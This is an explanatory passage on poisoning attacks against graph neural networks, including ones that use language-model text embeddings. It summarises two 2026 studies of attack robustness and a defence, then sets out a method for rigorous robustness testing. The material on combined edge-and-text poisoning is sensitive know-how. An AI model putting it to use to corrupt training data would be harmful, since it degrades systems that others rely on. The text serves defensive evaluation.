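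Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested 24 graph networks that use language models to turn each node's text into features. These networks lost less accuracy than a baseline with simpler text features when the attackers didn't know which model they were attacking. Editing edges and text together did more damage than editing either alone, so tests with only one kind of edit understated the risk. Cleaning the poisoned graphs with the language-model embeddings sometimes raised accuracy above its level on the original graph.

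*RGDM* (2026) includes a harder test of a defence that adds synthetic graph structures to the training data. The attacker knows about the defence and alters the graph after the synthetic structures have been added. With an attack budget of 25%, the defence still gave a statistically significant improvement on every dataset. The paper limits its conclusion to the attacks and budget it tested and doesn't present the result as a certificate.

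### Designing a robustness test

A sound test should run several searches with different weaknesses. For a knowledge graph, these could include enumeration with an effect estimate, a gradient search that checks a shortlist, and edits based on patterns such as symmetry. If the model has a defence, at least one search should account for it. All the searches need the same budget and the same rules about which edits are valid.

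The tester should use estimates only to choose the edits, and measure the damage by retraining from several random starting points. For each target, the most damaging result gives the best lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, but the largest of several noisy measurements will usually exaggerate the damage. The tester should therefore retrain on the chosen edits again and report the new results.

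Random controls should use the same number of edits from the same candidate set, and the same number of attempts if the attacker keeps the best of several. The tester also needs to retrain on the unedited data to measure how much of the drop comes from retraining alone.

Finally, the tester should try every edit on a problem small enough to allow it, such as the 784 possible additions for one target in Nations. This shows how much of the worst-case damage each search finds. If a search finds only half of it on a small graph, its failure to find a damaging edit on a large one is weak evidence that the data are safe. Even a search that does well on the small graph may do worse among millions of candidates.
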